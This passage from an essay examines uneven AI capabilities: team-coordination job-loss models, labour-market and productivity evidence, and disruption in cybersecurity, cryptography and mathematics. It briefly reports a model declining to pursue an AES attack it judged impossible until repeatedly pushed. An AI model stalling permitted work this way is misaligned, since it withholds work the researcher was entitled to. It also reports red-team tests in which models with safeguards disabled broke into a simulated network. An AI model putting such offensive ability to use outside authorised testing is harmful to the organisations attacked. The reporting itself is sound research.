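Adding more copies of the same AI doesn't raise this score, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. An uneven AI would gain more from a human partner. An AI with skills of 10 and 1 would score 1.8 however many copies worked together, but 5.2 in an equal partnership with the human writer. This advantage for people depends on different AI models having similar weaknesses, because companies could also combine models.

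A team's output also depends on how well its members work together, which Imas and colleagues call coordination. For a team of m members with average coordination c, they use:

output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, and the last is the output lost to keeping everyone informed and working toward the same goal. The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75 and do best in teams of six, where each member produces 13.8. In a larger team, meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefit of the extra members.

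Some people are valuable only in teams. In the example, a coordinator has a skill of 1 at both tasks, the worst score of anyone, but a coordination of 0.97. A company that chose staff by individual tests would never hire this person, yet adding one to a team of six raises its total output from 82.7 to 91.0.

AI could eventually coordinate much better than people do. Copies of a model can pass on everything they are working on without summarising it, and they can share one goal, whereas human colleagues forget things and have careers of their own to think about. In one version of the example, an AI copy costs as much to run as the wage people could get elsewhere. The cheaper producer is then simply whichever makes more per head. If the AI's skills stay at 4 and only its coordination improves, the formula gives:

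| AI's coordination | Best team size | Output per AI copy | Output per person in a human team | Coders and writers employed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | About 8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.84 | About 10 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | About 12 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 0.90 | About 17 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 0 |

Between the second and third rows, the AI's output rises by only 5%, but all twelve people lose their jobs. AI teams become slightly cheaper than human ones, and a company can run as many copies as it likes, so human teams can't compete at any wage their members would accept. The AI is still far worse than the coder at coding and than the writer at writing. If its coordination rose above 1, larger teams would always be more productive, and in a big enough market one AI company would take over the whole market.

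In the model, job losses are sudden when whole human teams compete with whole AI teams, but they can be gradual when people and AI work in the same company. In a version with such a company, the AI's skills rise from 3 to 3.4 while its coordination stays at 0.96. The company replaces its human specialists a few at a time, until none are left when the AI's skills reach about 3.3.

Real job losses would probably be less sudden than in the table, because workers differ in skill and in the lowest wage they would accept, and industries would reach the turning point at different times. Imas and colleagues call the formula for team output "a little 'ad hoc'" and stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They leave open whether AI's coordination will ever rise above 1.

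They think AI is fairly bad at coordinating for now. One study they cite found that systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and other work suggests that adding agents helps only about half as much as letting one agent think for longer. Fable 5.2 has since had mixed results. The agents it led built a working prototype operating system, but its bureaucracy nearly halted work on Mollick's 3D worlds.

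## What uneven AI has done to jobs and productivity so far

Models of firms and teams can produce sudden job losses or hardly any, depending on their inputs. Economists now also have about four years of data on real workers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI's capabilities were uneven throughout, so the data give some idea of whether AI can disrupt work before it loses its weaknesses.

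AI can have a large effect on one task without changing the wider economy. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large call centre, where generative AI helped workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced workers gained the most. A company with this gain could handle the same calls with 13% fewer people, handle more calls, or keep everyone and shorten the queue. Even if it cut jobs, the workers might find others, leaving total employment unchanged. Effects on tasks, hiring, total employment and growth therefore need separate evidence.

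### Office jobs that companies never filled

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The country has about 31.9 million of these jobs and would have had about 33.4 million on the old trend, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or about 4.5% (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

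White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies mostly shed these white-collar jobs by hiring less rather than by laying people off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

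The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated 3 million, twice that number. His *Three Million Missing Jobs* looked at finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, and used growth from 2015 to 2019 as the baseline. Employment in these industries grew by 1.9% a year in that period, and by early 2026 it was about 8% below that trend. With a trend of 1.4% a year, the same method would give a shortfall of about 1.9 million.

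The timing suggests that AI did not cause all of this decline. White-collar employment started falling only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganised around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that these industries were losing jobs long before AI threatened them on a large scale. The Burning Glass researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge as other possible causes.

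Levanon doesn't think over-hiring explains much. The technology companies best known for it are mostly in the information sector, which accounts for less than a tenth of the missing jobs. Employment in these industries had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022, and the gap has kept widening since, whereas the effects of a temporary shock should fade. But Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that an executive whose company had publicly blamed AI for layoffs privately described them as "right-sizing" after hiring too many people.

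Levanon also treats the breadth of the shortfall as a sign of AI, since information, finance, and professional and business services are all about 8% below trend. But the similar shortfalls could equally be evidence against AI as the main cause. If these industries use AI to different extents, we would expect them to have lost different shares of their jobs, so a common cause such as interest rates might fit better. AI may have deepened a slump that it did not start, but we can't tell from these comparisons by how much.

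### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), comes closer to isolating AI's effect because it compares workers of the same age in different occupations. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

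| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |

Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 89% of its 2022 level, which is 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, less than a year ago. Experienced workers have no comparable shortfall.

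The change came from hiring, as in the Burning Glass report. Young people in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than in 2022, but companies hired fewer young people into those jobs.

The researchers also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts people's conversations with Claude by work task and records whether people hand the task over to Claude or work on it together. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had employment growth about ten percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly work with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers.

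One might expect this if AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and much worse at what they learn from experience. That weakness would then protect senior accountants but do little to protect graduates who hope to become accountants.

But the estimate shrinks when the researchers account for other differences between occupations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

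| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), an earlier note by the same researchers, also concluded that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

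Adjusting for education makes a big difference, which has two possible explanations. Something other than AI may have hurt the kinds of jobs that graduates do. For example, graduates usually start work at 22 or later, so a general hiring freeze would hit this age group harder in graduate jobs. Or AI may be particularly good at graduate work, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the first explanation. But after all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a large effect or none.

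*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary, gives two more reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before generative AI, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent large companies, than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. AI is still a better explanation for this pattern than for the white-collar shortfall as a whole, since interest rates alone would not particularly affect young people in the occupations where AI takes over tasks.

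### How fast an occupation shrinks when it stops hiring beginners

Even if AI caused most of the gap, the result would support parts of both the gradual-change view and the compatibility view. In a dull future, declining occupations shrink mainly because fewer young people enter them, and the exposed occupations seem to be changing in this way.

In a hypothetical occupation that people enter at 22 and leave 40 years later, 2.5% of workers retire in a normal year and the same number of beginners replace them. If companies permanently hired 19% fewer beginners, the occupation would shrink by just under 0.5% a year and would take 40 years to become 19% smaller. Even if they hired no beginners, it would shrink by only 2.5% a year, unless they also laid off experienced staff.

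This change would be gradual for the profession as a whole but abrupt for people leaving university, because nearly a fifth of the places they were counting on would have gone within four years. Catalini and colleagues warn that it could also leave employers short of experts later. This disruption could happen even while total employment in the occupation looked healthy, as the compatibility view allows.

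### A 19% loss inside a 6% gain

Losses like this hardly show up in national totals. Fewer than one in ten workers in the Stanford sample is aged 22 to 25, so a group of 10,000 workers with roughly the same mix might include 800 in that age group. If 57% of those 800 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, as in the study, that would be 456 people.

| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
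|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 456 | 406 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 344 | 378 | +10% |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 9,816 | +6.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,600 | +6% |

If young people in the more exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would be 502 of them instead of 406. Total employment would then have grown by 7% instead of 6%, or about a quarter of a percentage point more a year. A change in interest rates or immigration could easily hide a difference that small.

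Even the total for young people obscures the losses in the more exposed jobs. It fell only 2%, from 800 to 784, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of those losses. That growth helps people who can move into the less exposed jobs, but it is less help to someone who has just spent four years studying accounting.

The arithmetic also limits how much the Stanford result can support. Totals can stay stable despite serious losses in a small group, but showing that AI is hurting workers in general would require finding losses in other groups too. The researchers looked for such losses and found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

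### Studies that find little effect on employment

Other researchers have found no effect on the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used the Anthropic Economic Index to identify the occupations where people use AI most, then checked whether employment and pay there had changed more since 2023 than in other occupations.

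Employment had not detectably changed, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the exposed occupations. The effect was largest for service workers and other low earners, while top earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs.

The employment result doesn't contradict the Stanford study, because a comparison of whole occupations can easily miss a fall among workers under 26. The pay results are harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were adjusting employment rather than base pay, the reverse of what Edlich and Slok found. Edlich and Slok's pay result might also reflect a return to normal rather than an effect of AI, because low earners got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic.

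Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the wider evidence, mostly in June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been small and somewhat mixed. They see some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all.

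This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and it is the best evidence in the employment data for the gradual-change view. But Carollo and colleagues think that most of the transition is still to come, and that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

### Who uses AI, and where

One reason the totals are small is that people use AI far more for some kinds of work than for others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by how often people hand their tasks to Claude. The average occupation in the top group accounted for 0.73% of all conversations, about fifteen times the 0.05% average in the bottom group.

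Companies also differ a lot in how much they have gained from AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, divides them into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, a Chinese news article. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and are gaining a lot.

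Losses like these can offset much of the gains. If companies producing a tenth of the economy's output became 10% more productive, and companies producing another tenth became 5% less productive, overall productivity would rise by 0.5%. The more productive companies might still be taking customers from the rest.

Differences between countries are larger still. Murugan and colleagues calculated the exposure of 141 countries to AI by averaging the exposure of their jobs, weighted by the number of people who do them:

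national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × exposure of that occupation) ÷ all workers

The share of white-collar jobs accounts for 91% of the variation between countries in exposure to AI. Luxembourg, with its many bankers and insurers, is the most exposed at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, is the least exposed at 0.14. As an illustration, if office jobs had an exposure of 0.4 and all other jobs 0.15, the United States, where 61% of people do office work, would score about 0.30, and India, where 14% do, would score about 0.19.

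Actual use varies far more across countries than exposure does. An increase of 0.10 in a country's exposure goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person. If this relationship held exactly, people in a country as exposed as Luxembourg would use Claude more than 200 times as much as those in one as exposed as Burundi. Differences in income and internet access presumably explain some of this gap.

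Exposure measures how much of people's working time AI could save. It does not measure whether they will lose their jobs, but it gives some idea of where losses could be concentrated. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with data, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. India and Pakistan are exceptions, since many women there work in agriculture. A gain like the one in the call centre would also matter more in the Philippines than in most other countries, because call centres employ a large share of workers there.

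AI could affect people even in countries that hardly use it. Money sent home by workers in Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, according to Murugan and colleagues, and Russia is much more exposed to AI than Tajikistan. If Russian employers needed fewer migrant workers, Tajik families could lose income without using AI themselves. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and many migrants do physical work that AI can't do. If it did happen, a country's own adoption figures could understate the disruption it faces.

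### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies' spending on data centres adds to demand whether or not the AI in them is useful. Workers who use AI may also produce more per hour, which is what makes a country richer in the long run.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on the data-centre construction boom at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. To estimate the effect, Furman put the excess into a model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. American companies import about three quarters of what they buy for data centres, and imports don't add to GDP, so about 1.0 of the 1.3 percentage points drops out. Furman concludes that the boom has made GDP about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise be.

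The stock market boom has affected the economy about as much as the construction boom. Investors expect AI companies to make large profits, so share prices have risen, and people who feel richer spend more. Together the two booms have raised GDP by about 0.6% and reduced unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that these numbers come from a single model. In that model, if both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, which is unpleasant but well short of a recession.

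None of this is evidence of how much AI can do, because the effect on spending today would be the same whether investors are right or wrong about AI's future. The boom may also eliminate some jobs in parts of the economy that don't use AI, because extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher. Excluding data centres and power, spending on non-residential construction has fallen by 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs. A builder who lost work for this reason would have lost it because of AI spending, not AI's abilities.

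Furman thinks AI use is beginning to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he suggested AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. He put productivity growth over that period at 2.1% a year, which adds up to roughly 14% by mid-2026. AI would then account for about 3% of that growth.

### What the latest productivity figures can detect

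Productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and revised the estimate to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
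| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth in the latest year was barely above its average since 2019, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the faster growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. This growth is also close to the average since 1947, so the years before the pandemic look more unusual than the present ones.

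Growth within the third quarter was faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, but figures for such short periods are unreliable. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate on 6 November, and the revision a month later added 1.3 percentage points. If AI were raising productivity by 0.2 percentage points a year, the effect would be undetectable in one quarter's data.

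An effect ten times that size would be hard to miss by now, but none appears in the data. This favours the gradual-change view over the claim that AI has already transformed the American economy. It is weaker evidence against the compatibility view, which requires only that AI disrupt some jobs or institutions. Productivity growth of 2.4% could easily coexist with a fifth fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations.

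The figures are even less useful for judging the temporary-weakness view, whose supporters expect the large effects to come after AI has taken over AI research. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, while some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10%. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5%, and in a little over seven at 10%. The two paths would be easy to tell apart after a few years, but the data up to 2026 mostly come from companies that have barely started using AI.

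## How one strong capability can disrupt a field

An AI capability too narrow to affect national statistics can still disrupt a single field. Weak links are a reason to expect such a capability to cause harm before it creates wealth because, as Jones warns, an attacker has to break only one link, while faster growth requires AI to automate nearly all of them. His example is a criminal who uses AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

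The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a company has ten equally important tasks, and its output on only one of them changes.

| Amount done of that one task | Change in output if σ is 1/2 | Change in output if σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | +10% | +5% |
| Twice as much | +5% | +4% |
| Half as much | −9% | −14% |
| A tenth as much | −47% | −74% |
| None | −100% | −100% |

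An AI that was brilliant at one of these tasks and useless at the other nine would add little to output. But if its one skill let someone disable a task, the company could lose almost everything. AI's weaknesses may therefore delay its benefits more than its dangers.

This doesn't always hold, because attackers have weak links too. Suppose a theft takes four steps (finding a flaw, getting in, staying unnoticed and moving the money) and each works 10% of the time. One attempt in 10,000 then succeeds. If AI raises the success rate of the first two steps to 90%, 81 attempts in 10,000 succeed, because 99% of those that get past the first two steps still fail at one of the others. But a thief willing to steal from any company can try a thousand of them and expect about eight successes, compared with about a one in ten chance of even one without AI.

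Defenders can also use AI, and they can make a link less essential, for example by keeping a spare system. If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time. The spare helps much less if both systems run the same flawed software.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The best evidence on AI's hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network so far, and it imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests, AISI deliberately left a way in for models to find, but this time it left none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent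 five months building the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Twelve successes in a row is a small sample, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of achieving it. Even so, the change since the spring is large. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI test with 32 steps and a planted route. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

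Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions of the December result. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching the network and trying to remove the intruder. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

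The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out the middle of an attack without human help, but much weaker evidence that it can get in from outside or stay unnoticed, which could be the steps that limit an attacker. AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside and from inside separately. It also regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, since more time or better tools might take them further.

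Tests on real software and hardware also show a limit. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, as we would expect from a jagged frontier, though the difference could be chance.

### Ordinary attacks, in much larger numbers

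Real attackers have so far used AI in less impressive ways. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap AI models. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and the agency thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

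AI can cause this kind of trouble without being superhuman at anything. An exposed password or key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can search without pause and find it in minutes. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Defenders have gained a lot too. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

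But finding flaws is only part of defence. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can hand over more of their work to AI because they get a clear signal when something works. Defenders get no such signal, and they have to act on live systems that the company depends on, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business as effectively as an attack can.

For these reasons, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he calls AI's greater usefulness to attackers an inconvenient truth. Attackers already benefit from the asymmetry Jones describes, since they need only one flaw, and their work is also better suited to AI. Their advantage might shrink if defenders built realistic copies of their networks on which AI could safely test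 repairs.

AI has so far forced software makers to fix flaws much faster and made neglecting basic security more dangerous, but it hasn't made established defences obsolete. The NCSC responded to AISI's result with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and wants organisations to reassess now how well they could withstand an attack. Many may have to reorganise their security even though AI is still poor at much of the other work they do.

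### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptography is an unusually clear example of a weak link, because millions of organisations rely on the same few methods. One of these is the digital signature, which lets a browser check that a website is genuine. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for more schemes that would resist such an attack. Researchers at Leiden University helped design one of the candidates, HAWK, which the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes as experimental.

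HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with Claude was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. Two AI agents investigated the idea, and one rejected it too early as infeasible. The other made it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack was sound.

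The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought. That would have removed much of its appeal, which was efficiency. Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

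Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) stresses that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied those tools more thoroughly than anyone before. Many other methods have had less scrutiny than they deserve, so the same persistence could expose flaws in them too.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery protected people who might have relied on it later. People found flaws this way before AI was involved. For example, a laptop could break SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, in an hour. Jones's asymmetry matters much more once a method is in wide use, because an attacker needs only the flaw, while replacing the method means updating software everywhere.

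Organisations are already moving to new cryptographic methods because of quantum computers. According to Cryptography Engineering, there could therefore be no better time for AI to become good at finding flaws, unless it also undermines all the new methods.

By December the AI companies had become more guarded. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They had told the government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

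This is a big change for a field that builds trust in its methods by letting everyone attack them in public. Secrecy can give people time to replace a weak method, but it also stops outsiders from checking the result. The secrecy may not last long either, because if other flaws are like HAWK's, a rival with a similar model and $100,000 could find them independently.

### Proofs without new questions

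AI can disrupt the work of mathematicians. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described it in a post called *The Mathocalypse*. On 20 November Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster published a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluid equations can produce infinite speeds even without an outside force. Computers can check all four proofs.

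Toby Ord argued in August, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, that proof is only one part of mathematics. He compares the automation of proof with two earlier changes. Mathematicians once spent much of their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over completely. Software later automated much of the work of solving equations and rearranging formulas. Both changes freed mathematicians for more interesting work, and Ord thinks the automation of proof could do the same.

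He puts two activities above proof, one of which is asking the right questions. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still get almost nowhere by working through them in order. Even a perfect judge of which questions are interesting would fail, because it couldn't consider them all. Mathematicians somehow go more or less straight to good questions.

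Ord measures a good question's contribution in bits, the basic units of information. The answer to a yes/no question is one bit, so if a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question supplies 199 and learning that the statement is true supplies the last. But information is a poor measure of effort. Riemann supplied nearly all the bits of his hypothesis when he stated it in 1859, and finding the last one took 167 years.

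The other activity is opening new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces. Ord thinks someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved space to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures drawn in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way about whether AI can ask good questions, partly because nobody has a good test. Without a test, developers also have no obvious way to train the skill. He accepts that AI may learn it, perhaps very quickly.

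Patel replied that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He is right that AI can transform mathematics by answering questions people have already asked, and mathematicians have a large stock of them. All four of the autumn proofs settled such questions, so they don't count against Ord's argument. That argument will matter more if AI works through the best of the stock and mathematicians need new questions.

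Ord describes moving from proving theorems to setting the field's direction as a promotion. That may be true for the mathematicians who make the move, but history suggests that very few people open new fields. Someone whose career consists of proving moderately difficult theorems might have less to do.

### Twice as many papers to review

Theoretical computer science has already had to change its rules. STOC is one of its leading conferences, and researchers there build careers on the papers it accepts. The committee for the 2027 edition says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, it set out experimental rules:

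- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each one needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need nearly 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400. AI probably explains much of the increase, but we can't tell from the total how many of the papers people would have written without it, or how many of the additional papers are any good.

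The video rule is a response to AI's uneven capabilities. A difficult, correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. Now that AI can write the proof, the committee needs separate evidence of understanding. A video is weaker evidence than live questioning, since an author could presumably memorise an explanation that AI had written, but questioning authors live about 1,665 papers would take a lot of time.

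This fits the definition of disruption, since a change within about a year forced an institution to reorganise. AI became very good at one part of the field's work, and the rest of the system worked less well because it had relied on that part being slow and difficult. This happened without AI replacing the people in the field.

### Why these fields may be unusual

Security, cryptography and mathematics all have results that are easy to check. A hacker either gets in or doesn't, and software such as Lean can verify a proof. Little is lost when an attempt fails, so one success can make up for thousands of failures.

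Anthropic's cryptography work shows how much it matters whether a result is easy to check. Besides the attack on HAWK, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Both projects cost about $100,000 and used the same model. The attack on HAWK is a program that anyone can run against a weakened version of the scheme, and it recovers the key within hours. The attack on AES is far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

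Claude's judgement was also a weakness in the AES project. At first it wouldn't try to improve on the best known attack, because it thought this was impossible. It kept looking for easier targets until the researcher told it several times to find something worth publishing.

Cryptography Engineering warns that models are still better at producing results that only look right than real ones. Even a proof in Lean can mislead if the theorem statement is wrong, and it often takes an expert to notice. Where results are hard to check, a strong capability may therefore give people more to read long before it adds to what they know.

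The work in these three fields is also almost entirely digital. Claude could run its experiments on HAWK without recruiting patients, building equipment or waiting for a customer to reply.

Digital capabilities spread quickly as well. Jones notes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are rare, whereas AI could put dangerous abilities in many people's hands. In 2025 the best models anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on AISI's hacking tests. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the leading models' most recent jumps. If a downloadable model matched GPT-6.2 Astra within six months, people could have its hacking skills without OpenAI's safeguards by about May 2027.

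Much of the economy lacks at least one of these features. In radiology, for example, a strong capability changed less than people expected. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more. Scans are digital and software is easy to copy, but a wrong diagnosis may take months to discover, and radiologists do more than read scans. Jones thinks automating three quarters of the tasks in such a job can raise the pay of the people who do the rest.

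The three fields also attract attention because AI has done something spectacular in each. If we picked fields at random, we would probably find many more like radiology. But AI's effects on security and cryptography spread to other fields. A hospital where nobody uses AI still runs software and relies on digital signatures, and it may have to replace both quickly if somebody else uses AI to find a flaw.
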